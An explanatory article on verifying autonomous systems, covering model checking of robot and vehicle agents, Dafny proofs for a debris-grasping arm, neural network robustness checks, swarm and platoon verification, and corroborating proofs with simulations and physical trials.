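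In one example from Dennis and colleagues, a robot searches a grid of nine squares for a person under rubble. The model checker established that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot will really find the person, the researchers had to assume that it believes it sees the person exactly when they are in the same square, that it always knows which square it is in, and that the person stays still. If the person moved, they could crawl from an unsearched square into a searched one, and the robot could finish its round without meeting them.

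A second example, a car's adaptive cruise control, shows what can go wrong on the other side of the dividing line. Dennis and colleagues proved that the agent accelerates only when it believes the gap to the car in front is safe. For what counts as safe they relied on separate work on the physics. Suppose the following car, at speed *v*, may accelerate at up to *A* for a reaction time *ε* before it brakes at *b*. If both cars start at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap has to exceed

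(*A*/*b* + 1)(*Aε*²/2 + *εv*).

At 30 metres per second, with *A* = 2 m/s², *b* = 6 m/s² and half a second to react, the required gap is 20.3 metres. If a programmer left out the term *εv*, the car would accept a gap of 33 centimetres. The proof about the agent would still hold, because it assumes that another part of the car has calculated "safe" correctly.

Even the decisions alone can produce too many states to search. For a satellite whose three thrusters might fail, checking one property took 79 minutes and covered 16,609 states. For a stronger property, the researchers could allow only one thruster to fail, because a model in which all three could fail was too large to build in a reasonable time. Computers have become faster since 2013, but each additional kind of failure still multiplies the work.

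### Grasping a spent rocket motor

In *Formal Modelling and Runtime Verification of Autonomous Grasping for Active Debris Removal* (2022), Farrell, Mavrakis and colleagues worked on a robot arm that has to grasp a spent rocket motor by its nozzle and pull it in. The software was almost complete when they began. They derived 20 requirements from two general ones, that the arm must grasp the motor at the best point and must not collide with it. They wrote each of the 20 in a restricted form of English that NASA's FRET tool translates into temporal logic.

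The software that filters the camera's data and chooses a grasp was checked with Dafny, a program verifier. The user states what must be true before and after each routine runs, and Dafny tries to prove that whenever the first condition holds, the second will hold after the routine has run. A loop also needs an invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. For a loop that searches a list for the best grasp, the invariant is that the grasp currently stored is the best of those examined so far. If this is true at the start and each pass preserves it, the stored grasp is the best in the list when the loop ends, however long the list is.

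In this way the researchers proved, among other things, that the filtered data are never empty and that the chosen grasp has the best angle score. Both proofs apply to a Dafny version of the software, but the robot runs Python. Some Python library functions don't exist in Dafny, so the researchers wrote simplified substitutes. Dafny also calculates with exact real numbers, which computers normally approximate.

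The proof that the filtered data are never empty, as required, needed an extra rule. If the filter would remove every point, the Dafny version returns the original points instead, even though the filter was supposed to remove them.

The researchers checked eight requirements with runtime monitors, including two on the filter's input and output that they also handled in Dafny. A runtime monitor is software that checks during operation whether a stated property still holds, but here the monitors read log files after each run. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025), a later retrospective, says the team added them "to bridge the gap between system models and reality". For the three requirements that had neither a proof nor a monitor, the team placed the camera at the right distance by hand, kept the target still, and watched the arm to see that it followed its path.

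To test the monitors, they reduced the grip force to 40 newtons, below the required 180. The nozzle slipped out of the gripper, and the monitors for grip force and pulling distance both reported a violation. The test covered only one fault, of a kind the monitors were meant to detect, so it doesn't show how many other faults they would miss.

The unplanned failures are more informative. The requirements for force and pulling distance were both met in simulation but not on the physical testbed. The required force was 180 newtons, the gripper's maximum, which the real gripper could not always reach, and a safety mode stopped the real arm from pulling far enough. After experiments, Farrell and colleagues loosened the force requirement to between 100 and 180 newtons and lowered the minimum pull from 0.3 to 0.2 metres (the paper's discussion gives the unit as centimetres, but its list of requirements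 gives metres). The proofs about choosing a grasp were unaffected because they did not involve force. Validation is needed to determine whether 100 newtons would hold a real motor in orbit.

### A whole range of drone missions

In 2026, Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, used a logic solver to check a whole range of drone missions at once. Their drone crosses a three-dimensional grid by fixed rules: it heads for its destination, climbs to avoid obstacles and sidesteps no-fly zones. The obstacles and zones have no fixed positions or sizes. Each of these quantities is an unknown with a permitted range, and the solver has to decide whether

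there is an arrangement *θ* and a flight *X*₀, …, *X*ₖ that follows the rules in *θ* and breaks a requirement.

The requirements are to stay clear of obstacles and zones, keep below the altitude limit, not run out of battery, and land at the destination within *K* steps. If the solver finds values that break a requirement, they describe a specific mission that fails. If it proves that no such values exist, no arrangement within the ranges can make the mission fail.

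The solver can rule out collisions without trying the arrangements one at a time. Trying each one would be hopeless, because the ranges that the researchers call "safe" allow about 5 × 10¹⁶ arrangements of two obstacles and two zones. In one published case, the drone never goes beyond 28 on the grid's *y*-axis and every obstacle and zone starts at 38 or more, so comparing those two numbers is enough to rule out every collision.

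The case is also an easy one, because Ain and colleagues placed the "safe" ranges away from the drone's route and the "risky" ones on or near it. On a grid of 100 × 100 × 100, all 3,643 completed queries about safe ranges ended without a counterexample, and all 3,526 about risky ranges produced one. None of these queries took more than ten seconds, which is impressive, but a person with a map could have guessed most of the answers. A harder test would put obstacles near enough for the drone to need its avoidance rules, but leave enough room for them to work.

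Here, "no counterexample found" means that the solver completed its search without finding one, not that it ran out of time. This establishes that this set of rules meets the requirements for every arrangement within the ranges, with at most the stated number of obstacles and within *K* steps. The proof doesn't cover a fifth obstacle when the model has four, or an obstacle that moves. The model also leaves out speed and the vehicle's dynamics, and it checks the drone's position only at grid points, so the proof doesn't cover a gust of wind between two points.

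### After the alarm

A runtime monitor avoids the problem of too many states because it follows only the run that takes place. In the debris study, one monitor checks that the gripper closes only near the chosen point. Until the gripper closes, the verdict is "satisfied so far". When it closes, the verdict becomes "violated so far" until a message confirms the position. A wrong position makes the violation final. If the run ends while the verdict is "satisfied so far", the requirement has held for that run.

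A monitor can detect some violations only when it is too late to prevent them. The monitor for the doorway rule, for example, can report a violation only once the robot has blocked the door for five seconds. Engineers could set a warning at four seconds, but they would still have to decide what the robot should do next. Driving off may be dangerous if a child is standing in front of the robot. The monitor may also depend on the same camera that failed to recognise the doorway.

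Farrell and colleagues left the handling of failures out of the debris study. Practice varies, according to *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, a survey of developers by Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025). The most common response to a violation was to notify a human operator (30 per cent). Other responses were handing over control (20 per cent), taking an autonomous action (16 per cent) and treating the violation as a system failure (14 per cent).

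None of these responses is right in every situation. Farrell and colleagues describe in their 2026 workshop report a drone that loses its signal in an underground mine, so an operator cannot take over. The drone has to retrace its path and land by itself, and on the way back it could hit the mine's infrastructure or, at worst, start a fire or cause an explosion. The developers therefore had to derive safety requirements for the response and test it, as they would for any other behaviour.

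### Components that learned from data

The software that recognises doorways in a camera image is probably a neural network, trained on examples. Nobody can write a formula for "this picture contains a doorway", so nobody can prove that the network recognises every doorway. Researchers can prove narrower properties, such as that no small change to a particular image *x* alters the network's answer:

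for every *x*′ with |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *δ* in each pixel *i*, the answer for *x*′ is the same as for *x*.

One method is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. Take an invented network with two inputs, *x*₁ = 0.8 and *x*₂ = 0.3, that answers "doorway" when

*s* = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.5) − max(0, *x*₂)

is positive. If each input may vary by 0.05, the first term lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the second between 0.25 and 0.35. The score *s* is then at least 0.5 − 0.35 = 0.15, so the answer is "doorway" for every permitted input.

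If the inputs may vary by 0.15, the same calculation gives a lower limit of −0.15, which proves nothing either way. The score actually never falls below 0.15, because *x*₂ appears in both terms and cancels out, but the method treats the two terms as independent and so overestimates the score's range. In a network with many layers such overestimates accumulate, and more exact methods need more computing.

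In their workshop report, Farrell and colleagues describe the choice between explicit rules and learning as a compromise, because systems with explicit rules are often easier to verify but learned ones typically cope better with large problems. Their most advanced example of a learned system is a low-cost underwater vehicle that follows a pipe or cable. Its developers verified the neural networks that label sonar images and some aspects of the whole loop from sensing to movement. They also used online reachability, which calculates a region containing every position the vehicle could reach, while it is running, and they got some of the remaining evidence from simulation. Developers can now prove useful things about particular networks in a working vehicle, but they can't prove that the vehicle will recognise whatever it meets on the seabed.

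The method of Dennis and colleagues verifies the agent's decisions without verifying the network. The model checker tries every combination of perceptions, so the proof covers those decisions even when the network is wrong. But the robot can still block a doorway it has failed to detect.

### How often engineers use these methods

In the survey by Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues, automated model analysis was the least used method of checking autonomous components, at 3 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for simulation-based testing, 19 per cent for unit and integration testing, and 18 per cent for manual reviews. Only 34 people answered the question, so the 3 per cent represents one person if it is a share of respondents. For checking models rather than finished components, automated analysis reached 10 per cent among 37 respondents.

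The answers also date from April to June 2019, although the paper came out in 2025, and 40 per cent of those who answered a question about their industry worked in space. The survey is therefore weak evidence about driverless cars today. It does suggest that technical difficulty was not the only obstacle. Only 12 per cent of the components used machine learning, while 35 per cent used explicit rules, which suit model checking best. But developers wrote requirements in ordinary language more than twice as often as in a formal notation, and model checkers need formal requirements.

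### Proofs about models

A proof about a model doesn't cover failures that the model leaves out, which may include a gripper failing on the testbed. Dennis and colleagues close part of this gap by checking the program's own code, but their proof doesn't cover the hardware the code runs on or its surroundings.

Dennis and colleagues reply that any guarantee about the real world rests on assumptions. In a detailed model of the whole system, these assumptions can be hidden in code, where even its programmers may not notice them. In the rescue example, the assumptions are three written statements, and a rescue team can see at once that the third fails if the person can crawl.

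Written assumptions are also something engineers can measure. If a proof shows that the robot obeys its rule whenever assumptions *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ hold, then

P(rule broken) ≤ P(*A*₁ fails) + … + P(*A*ₙ fails).

Suppose the camera misses a doorway on one delivery in 1,000, the brakes fail to stop the robot in the right place on one in 2,000, and the map is wrong on one in 10,000. The robot then breaks the rule on at most 16 deliveries in 10,000, whether or not the three kinds of failure are independent. These figures have to come from trials in which the testers know where the doorways are, because the doorways the camera missed can't be identified from its own data.

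The reply is much weaker for assumptions that nobody wrote down. The invented controller's table of transitions always allows a robot at a doorway to drive on to clear pavement, but nobody listed this as an assumption. If a pedestrian stops in front of the robot, the robot will stand still at the doorway and the repaired controller will break its rule. A model checker would find this failure in two steps, but only once somebody had added the pedestrian to the model.

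## What changes when autonomous systems cooperate?

Two delivery robots reach the narrow entrance of a shopping arcade, one entering and the other leaving. Both follow the sensible rule of letting any other robot that is waiting go first. Each detects the other waiting and stays where it is, so neither gets through.

Testing either robot alone would reveal no fault. When the entrance is free, the robot drives through it. When a person comes the other way, the robot waits and then goes. The pair also keeps the rule that its makers probably cared about most, that two robots must never be in the entrance together:

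□ ¬(robot 1 inside ∧ robot 2 inside).

They break the rule that requires progress:

□ (robot *i* waiting → ◇ robot *i* inside), for *i* = 1 and 2.

In computer science, a safety property is a rule that something bad never happens, and a liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens. Robots are in deadlock when they are all waiting for one another.

The makers could let the robot with the lower serial number go first. That works for two robots, but on a busy day a robot with a high number could wait for hours while others pass. Or each robot could toss a virtual coin every second, start on heads, and stop again if the other starts too. Each second, exactly one robot starts with probability 1/2, so the chance that they are still stuck after *k* seconds is (1/2)ᵏ, which is below one in a thousand after ten seconds. But if both robots run the same random number generator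 from the same starting value, they will get the same result every time and never get through.

### Counting the states of a group

The controller in the earlier model-checking example had six states, so *n* such robots have 6ⁿ joint states. That makes 7,776 for five robots and about 8 × 10³⁸ for fifty.

Modern checkers can handle large numbers of states without listing them one by one, but they still reach a limit. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) checked a property of a 30-robot system with 1.3 × 10²⁷ states in 18 seconds. With 60 robots, the system had 3.6 × 10⁵⁷ states and the check took over 14 minutes. With 90 robots, the program had not finished building the model after an hour.

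If the robots are identical, it may be enough to record how many of them are in each state. The number of ways to distribute *n* identical robots over six states is

(*n* + 5)! / (*n*! 5!),

which gives 252 for five robots and 3,478,761 for fifty. A model checker can search a few million states easily.

This counting abstraction does not distinguish one robot from another. Suppose the counts at the arcade entrance always show one robot waiting and one inside. Every robot could be waiting a few seconds in a steady flow, or one robot could be waiting all day while the others pass. Engineers therefore cannot use the counts to check that every robot gets through. The counts also omit the robots' positions unless position is part of each robot's state, which soon makes the number of states large again. *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, a 2020 talk by Dixon, makes the same reservation that population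 models help as long as nobody needs to identify an individual robot.

### Guarantees that depend on one another

With assume-guarantee reasoning, engineers can avoid joint states by verifying each robot separately under a written assumption about the others, then checking that the others' guarantees make the assumption true. Dixon describes this method for the parts of a single robot, where the vision software's guarantee supplies the planner's assumption, and the planner's guarantee supplies the next part's assumption.

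The guarantees in that example run in one direction, but between two robots they are usually circular, because each robot's good behaviour depends on the other's. This circularity can be harmless for safety properties. Suppose each robot obeys the entrance rule at step *t* + 1 if the other has obeyed it up to step *t*. If both obey at the start, both will obey at every later step.

The same argument fails for progress. Let the two guarantees be

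◇(robot 2 passes) → ◇(robot 1 passes) and ◇(robot 1 passes) → ◇(robot 2 passes).

If neither robot ever passes, both statements are true, because an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. Progress can be proved only if one robot has a guarantee that does not depend on the other, which the serial-number rule provides.

A guarantee also has to hold along a whole line of vehicles. Suppose each vehicle in a convoy reacts slightly late and so brakes 5 per cent harder than the one in front. Any two neighbours would pass a test together. But if the leader brakes at 4 m/s², follower number *k* needs 4 × 1.05ᵏ m/s², and the fourteenth needs 7.9 m/s², more than the 7.8 m/s² possible on the road in the earlier cut-in example. The makers would need a stronger guarantee, such as one that each vehicle brakes no harder than the one in front.

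### From a few robots to any number

Dixon asks how anyone can be sure that a property verified for *n* robots still holds for *n* + 1. Parameterised verification tries to settle the matter for every group size at once. One way is to find a cutoff, a number *c* such that

the property holds for *c* robots if and only if it holds for every *n* ≥ *c*.

Checking one small group is then enough.

In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's example, each robot moves along its own track and has to stop between positions 2 and 4. Its sensor can be off by one position in either direction, so the robot stops when the reading is 3 or more. The robot can't stop too early, because the reading at position 1 is at most 2, and it can't overshoot, because the reading at position 4 is at least 3.

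The harder question is whether a stopped robot can infer that every other robot is also between 2 and 4. This question concerns two robots at a time, so the cutoff is two, and the result for a group of two also holds for 90 robots or 90,000. The program checked a group of two, which has 201 states, in under 0.1 seconds and confirmed that a stopped robot can make this inference. It cannot infer that the others have stopped too, because their sensors may read differently.

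The proof that the cutoff works has two halves. First, in any run of a larger group, the *k* robots that the property mentions do only what *k* robots could have done by themselves. Second, any run of *k* robots can become a run of a larger group if every extra robot copies the first robot. Adding robots therefore doesn't change what the *k* robots can do.

This argument holds only if all the robots are copies of one design and each action is something that one robot does alone or that all do together. The property must concern all possible runs, and it may not refer to "the next step", because a formula that does so can be used to count the robots. Without such restrictions the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every system. The robots at the arcade entrance fall outside this class because what one robot may do depends on what a particular other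 robot is doing. Cutoffs exist for other classes too, but most methods for finding them need special tuning for each class, according to *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems (technical report)* (2021).

Assuming a cutoff without proving it is risky, as an experiment from 2012 shows. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues, in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, checked the "alpha algorithm", a simple rule for keeping a swarm together that other researchers had already tried on real robots. Each robot drives forward and listens for its neighbours' radios. If it hears too few, it turns round, and when it regains contact it turns in a random direction. The requirement was that no robot should lose contact for good:

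□◇(robot *i* is in contact), for every *i*.

The robots all moved one step at the same time on a small grid whose opposite edges were joined. Two robots met the requirement on every grid tried, from 5 × 5 to 8 × 8, but three robots did not. In one counterexample, two robots head north together while the third heads south. After one step the third robot loses contact and turns round, but it moves at the same speed as the others and never catches up. Neither a longer radio range nor requiring contact with two neighbours fixed this. Dixon and colleagues recognised the behaviour as a known flaw in the algorithm and reproduced it in a separate simulation.

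The result also depended on an assumption about timing that is not part of the individual robot's rules. Even two robots, which passed when they moved simultaneously, could lose each other for good when they took turns. Under the loosest timing assumption, one robot could take hundreds of steps before the other took any. Dixon and colleagues judged simultaneous movement to be closest to how the real robots behaved.

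Requiring every robot to stay in contact with at least one other is too weak for a swarm of four or more. Two pairs could drive off in opposite directions and still meet the requirement. A property that means "the swarm stays together" for three robots may therefore mean something different for four.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, later combined counting with parameterised verification and tried the method on the alpha algorithm. They relaxed some of the restrictions on earlier methods, so that checking one abstract model can show whether a property holds for a swarm of any size.

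### Probabilities for a whole swarm

Many swarm rules involve chance, and their designers want to know how well the swarm will do overall. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* (Konur, Dixon and Fisher, 2010) models 100 to 500 robots that search for food and carry it to a nest. Each robot is searching, grabbing, depositing, homing or resting. The model keeps one counter for each state, and equations determine how many robots move from one state to another at each step. For example, if 20 robots are searching and each has a 10 per cent chance of finding food, the model moves two to "grabbing".

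A robot uses 50 units of energy per step when searching and 2 when resting, and each item of food gives the swarm 250. With these values, the swarm gained energy when the chance of finding food was above about 0.5 and lost it below that. The researchers then used PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance, to calculate the probability that the swarm would stay at or above its starting energy from step 2,000 to step 10,000. The result, 0.59, covers all swarm sizes from 100 to 500 and food-finding chances from 0 to 1, so it applies to that whole range of settings rather than to any particular swarm.

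A designer might find it more useful that the swarm's energy, which started at 2 million units, never fell below 1.9 million even as food became steadily scarcer. The checker established this for every swarm size in the range.

The model scales because it leaves out a lot of detail. In the example with 20 searching robots, there is a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) that none finds food in a given step, but in the model two always do. The model does not include the robots' positions, and Konur and colleagues left out the time that robots spend avoiding one another. A crowded nest could therefore bring the real swarm to a halt while the modelled swarm kept collecting food.

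The robots in this model also never break down. *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2020) adds faults. Any action may, with a stated probability, corrupt one of the robot's variables, for instance by reversing a yes-or-no value or raising a number by one. A designer can then ask whether the swarm recovers from such a fault with a probability above 0.9, however many robots it has. The general problem is undecidable here too, so the paper's procedure can't settle every case.

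### A verified platoon

A vehicle platoon is a convoy in which a professional driver leads and the vehicles behind follow automatically. Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, verified the procedures for joining and leaving a platoon. A vehicle joins in front of vehicle X as follows.

1. It sends a request to the leader, naming the place it wants.
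2. If the platoon is not full, the leader tells X to drop back. X reports when the gap has grown to about 17 metres.
3. The leader sends its agreement, and the driver of the joining vehicle changes lane by hand.
4. Automatic speed control brings the vehicle up behind the one in front. When it is less than 20 metres away, automatic steering takes over as well, and the vehicle reports to the leader.
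5. The leader tells X to close up to the normal gap of about 5 metres, and then confirms that the vehicle has joined.

To leave the platoon, a vehicle requests permission from the leader and waits for it. The vehicle then drops back to the maximum spacing and returns control of speed and steering to its driver. After the driver changes lane, the vehicle reports that it has left.

The researchers used the same kind of agent program as in the satellite and rescue examples, and the same model checker, which runs the real code. They proved that a vehicle never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed, never switches on automatic speed control until it believes it is in the right lane, and never switches on automatic steering until it believes it is close enough. They also proved that it never gives up automatic control unless it believes it has permission to leave, and that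 a vehicle that has asked to join, received agreement and not yet changed lane will eventually start to do so.

This took about 12 hours for one agent, so checking the whole platoon this way was infeasible. The proofs also concern only what one vehicle believes, and a vehicle may correctly believe that the leader has agreed but still find no gap.

Whether the leader agrees to let a vehicle join only when there is a gap depends on the behaviour of the whole group, so Kamali and colleagues built a second model from timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. They replaced the agent programs with simple automata that had the same inputs and outputs. With a leader and three followers, the model checker Uppaal took less than three seconds per property. It confirmed that whenever a vehicle receives agreement, the vehicle behind its intended place has already made room. It also confirmed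 that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50 seconds.

A theorem connects the two sets of results. Write *A* for an agent program, *A*′ for its simple replacement, *V* for the vehicle and *C* for the communications, and let ‖ mean "running together with". *V*° and *C*° are versions of the vehicle and the communications without clocks. For two vehicles, the theorem requires that

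- *V*₁° ‖ *A*₁ ‖ *C*° and *V*₂° ‖ *A*₂ ‖ *C*° both satisfy the rules about beliefs, and
- *V*₁ ‖ *A*₁′ ‖ *C* ‖ *A*₂′ ‖ *V*₂ satisfies the rules about timing.

The complete system *V*₁ ‖ *A*₁ ‖ *C* ‖ *A*₂ ‖ *V*₂ then satisfies both.

Removing clocks from the model changes "a message arrives within three seconds" to "a message arrives eventually". The untimed version allows everything the timed version allows and more, so any rule that holds in the untimed version also holds in the timed one. Replacing the agents with simple automata leaves the timing unchanged, because the agents compute so quickly that the model gives their reasoning no duration. The method works only if no rule combines timing with the agents' reasoning, as "the vehicle believes that it will finish within five seconds" does.

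The weakest part is the match between each agent program and the automaton that replaces it, because the researchers built the automata by hand. They derived formulas from the automata and checked them on the agent code, but the published numbers don't quite agree. The paper gives 5 to 15 seconds for changing the spacing, but the joining and leaving times that the researchers confirmed with Uppaal add up only if this takes 15 to 25 seconds. Either one of the figures is a misprint or the model differs from its description. Kamali and colleagues hoped to generate the automata directly from the code, which would remove this kind of doubt.

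The result covers only three followers and a leader that handles one request at a time. It also leaves out steering and speed control. *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies* (2018) covers these and distinguishes controllers that use a vehicle's own sensors from those that rely on messages between vehicles, a distinction that matters when messages are late.

### Late messages, shared causes and different makers

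Suppose two vehicles travel at speed *v* with a gap *d*, and both can brake equally hard. If the second starts to brake *τ* seconds after the first, it travels *vτ* further before it stops, so it avoids a collision only if

*d* > *vτ*.

At 25 metres per second, with the platoon's normal gap of 5 metres, the delay has to stay below 0.2 seconds. A platoon with an unreliable radio link should therefore open its gaps or break up. Kamali and colleagues intended their vehicles to do both, but the code they verified includes neither procedure. When they added the procedures, the number of states grew so much that the checker could not verify any property.

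Lost messages cause a different problem. If the leader receives no message from a joining vehicle within the time allowed, it treats the lane change as failed and orders X to close up. But if the vehicle did change lane and only its report was lost, X has been ordered to close a gap with a vehicle in it, and only X's own sensors can prevent a crash. The timed model does not include this case because its channels never lose a message. Requiring more acknowledgements reduces the risk but can't remove it, since the last message in any exchange may be lost.

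Several members of a group can also fail together for one reason. In May 2026, about a thousand drones were flying over Darling Harbour during the Vivid Sydney festival when many of them left their formation. Almost 90 fell into the water, and nobody was hurt. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (Mejias and Roberts, 2026) reports that the failure has been blamed on radio interference, but cites no official finding. Display drones usually follow a preset flight plan, so this was probably not a swarm in the strict sense, but the drones shared airspace and radio conditions, as the members of a swarm would.

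The failure rate of a single drone does not show how likely many drones are to fail at once. Suppose that each of a thousand drones has a one in 1,000 chance of falling during a show. If they fail independently, the fleet loses one drone per show on average and will practically never lose 90 at once. Suppose instead that interference brings down 90 randomly chosen drones in one show out of every 90, and that nothing else goes wrong. The fleet still loses one drone per show on average, and each drone still has a one in 1,000 chance of falling, so testing drones one at a time would give the same failure rate in both cases.

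Backup members help much less when failures share a cause. If any one of three robots can finish a job and each fails independently 1 per cent of the time, all three fail once in a million jobs. If there is also a one in 1,000 chance of interference that stops all three, the group fails about once in 1,000 jobs, and a fourth robot would make almost no difference.

Mejias and Roberts argue that the safety of autonomous aircraft depends on how they respond to failures as well as on preventing them. In a group, these responses can also interfere with one another. Returning to the launch point is a sensible response for one drone that loses its signal, but if 90 drones do so simultaneously, they converge on the same small area. Similarly, the Coco delivery robots that clogged a Chicago pavement had all rerouted at once.

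A further difficulty arises when members come from different makers, who may interpret the same message differently. In the platoon, X is supposed to report when it has finished making room, but a lorry from another maker might report as soon as it receives the order. Both lorries would meet their own specifications, but with the second one the leader would give its agreement while the gap was still 5 metres. A shared message format would not prevent this, because a correctly formatted report can still be sent too early.

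Mixed groups are also harder to verify. The cutoff theorem applies only to identical robots, and counting works less well with several types. If 25 of the 50 six-state robots come from one maker and 25 from another, the engineers have to count the two groups separately, and the number of possible sets of counts rises from about 3.5 million to about 2 × 10¹⁰.

### Searching for layouts that break a swarm

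When a swarm is too complicated to prove anything useful about it, developers can still search for situations in which it fails. Wei (2018), in *Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms*, a doctoral thesis from the University of York, used simulation to compare such a search with random testing. Each test arranged obstacles in a 6-by-6-metre arena, always leaving a clear path to the goal. The search first ran the swarm in 20 random arrangements, then combined and slightly altered arrangements, favouring those in which the swarm did badly. It repeated this process for 30 to 50 generations.

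In the flocking experiments, ten robots had to follow another one across the arena without losing anybody. Wei measured how well they were aligned with

*ψ* = (1/*N*) |Σ e^(i*θₙ*)|,

where *θₙ* is the direction that robot *n* faces and *N* is the number of robots. The value is 1 if they all face the same way and 0 if their directions cancel out. The score for a run was (1 + *ψ*)*R* / 2*T*, where *R* of the *T* robots were still in the flock at the end, or zero if fewer than five were left. One robot out of ten facing backwards lowers *ψ* to 0.8 and the score from 1 to 0.9.

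The average score was 0.22 in the evolved arrangements and 0.65 in the random ones, but this comparison exaggerates the search's advantage. Wei ran 5,000 simulations with each method, then compared the search's final 100 arrangements with 100 picked at random from the 5,000 random ones. A tester would look at the worst random cases rather than typical ones.

The comparison of failure types is fairer. Wei sorted the failures into 20 types by the angle and relative speed at which part of the flock broke away. Random testing and the search each used 12,000 simulations. Random testing produced eight types, while the search's final 400 arrangements alone produced those eight and nine more. The types describe how a flock split, not why, so the 17 types may not be 17 separate faults.

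In the second case study, 20 robots had to carry food to a nest 4 metres away. Some stopped to act as beacons for the others to follow. The robots failed to establish a route in 91 of 100 evolved arrangements and in 24 of 100 random ones. If the random sample was typical, the 3,000 random simulations it came from contained around 700 such failures, so a tester could have found many without the search. The search was better at producing severe failures. The swarm brought back no food in 35 of the evolved arrangements, compared with two of the random ones.

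Wei traced one of these failures to the robots' always turning left to avoid obstacles. Three obstacles near the food could send a robot round the same loop indefinitely. A robot carrying food could not stop and become a beacon, so it kept circling until another robot happened to get in its way and change its direction. The loop trapped up to six robots at once. According to the published description, the algorithm worked with and without obstacles, and it had done so in the four layouts its designers tried.

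The obvious repair was to let each robot turn left or right at random. This freed the robots from that trap, but the swarm did hardly any better when Wei ran a new search against the repaired version. A second repair steered robots towards a beacon while obstacles pushed them away. In arrangements evolved against this version, the swarm collected 2.2 items of food on average, compared with 0.7 for the original algorithm in the same arrangements. The repaired swarm had collected 4.2 on the old arrangements, so a developer who reused the old tests would have overestimated its performance by almost a factor of two.

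All these robots had perfect sensors and never broke down, because Wei wanted to isolate faults in the algorithms. Only the obstacles varied from test to test. A similar search could also vary message loss or when interference begins, but the simulator would first have to represent both realistically.

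## How can proofs, simulations and physical trials check one another?

Engineers can tell whether a simulator represents lost messages or a crowded arena realistically only by comparing it with something else. A proof covers every case of a simplified model, a simulation covers a sample of more detailed cases, and a physical trial covers a few real ones. Corroboration means checking the same requirement with several of these methods and comparing the results. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) describes it as combining "mutually consistent evidence" from diverse methods.

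If a proof and a simulation give different results for the same requirement, at least one of them is wrong. A model may leave something out, someone may have mistranslated the requirement, or a tool may contain a bug. Looking for the cause can expose these errors, and often reveals something about the robot as well.

### Handing over a table leg

*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016) applies this to a humanoid robot that helps a person assemble a table. The robot picks up a table leg, holds it out, and lets go when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling. Handovers had to succeed at least 95 per cent of the time in a factory, or 60 per cent in a research laboratory.

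The researchers began with a formal model in the probabilistic model checker PRISM and got a success rate of practically 100 per cent. A simulation that ran the robot's own code gave 80 per cent, because the simulated robot kept dropping the leg, which the formal model did not allow for. But the real robot dropped the leg only three times in 100 trials of picking it up and carrying it, so the simulation was wrong too. Of 100 handovers to ten volunteers, 88 succeeded. If the true success rate were 95 per cent, 88 or fewer successes would occur only about 0.4 per cent of the time.

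The least obvious mistake was in the formal model. It let each sensor take reading after reading until one was right, so a sensor error cost only a moment. In the trials, such errors ruined the whole handover. The robot kept its grip in 98 handovers, and of these the pressure sensor spoiled seven and the location tracking three. Webster and colleagues changed the model to take one reading per sensor. They also added a 2 per cent chance of dropping the leg and a software crash that had occurred once in 500 simulations. The model then gave

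(1 − 7/98) × (1 − 3/98) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) = 0.880.

After similar tuning, the simulation gave 87.8 per cent, so the three methods now agreed almost perfectly. But except for the crash, every failure rate in the formula comes from the trials, so multiplying them together was very unlikely to give a figure far from 88 per cent. The result confirms that the researchers had understood the failures, but it isn't a third measurement of the success rate. A harder test would have been to tune the models on five of the volunteers and predict the results for the other five.

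The methods were more useful where each covered something the others had missed. If a crash happens once in 500 runs, a hundred trials have about an 82 per cent chance of missing it. The volunteers were always ready to take the leg, so only the models could test what the robot does when a person is not ready. The robot often came within 10 centimetres of the person in the trials, but never did in the simulation.

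The robot also had to start at a restricted speed, and it broke this rule in 20 of 98 trials and 63 of 500 simulations. The researchers had not adjusted the simulator to match the rate in the trials, so the rough agreement about speed is better evidence of the simulator's accuracy than the close agreement about handovers.

### AERoS and the rules for a swarm

Extending corroboration beyond such narrowly defined tasks is an open problem, according to Farrell and colleagues. Researchers in Bristol have tried it on a swarm of robots that runs a public cloakroom, storing guests' jackets and bringing them back. The rules for this swarm came from AERoS, a six-stage process for building a safety case for emergent behaviour. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) adapted the process from the University of York's guidance on machine learning.

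1. **Scope.** The developers describe the swarm, its surroundings and its hazards, such as robots that block a critical path.
2. **Requirements.** They turn the hazards into measurable limits on the whole swarm and validate those limits.
3. **Data.** They decide what information each robot may have and which conditions the tests must include.
4. **Behaviour.** They design rules for the individual robot and test whether the swarm does its job.
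5. **Verification.** They check the swarm against the limits, with a method that suits each one. A faulty wheel is easier to simulate or stage than to describe in a formal model, while a formal model suits a limit on how long robots stand still.
6. **Deployment.** They put the behaviour on real robots, write down where they expect reality to differ from the tests, and test again.

At each stage the developers also fill in part of the safety case, and they can return to an earlier stage if a later one reveals a problem.

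The limits cover normal operation, operation with faults, and the worst acceptable case. In a day without faults, for example, the swarm must have fewer than one collision at more than 0.5 metres per second. Robots must stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest. Each limit is on a measurable quantity, which is an improvement on "the swarm shall be safe".

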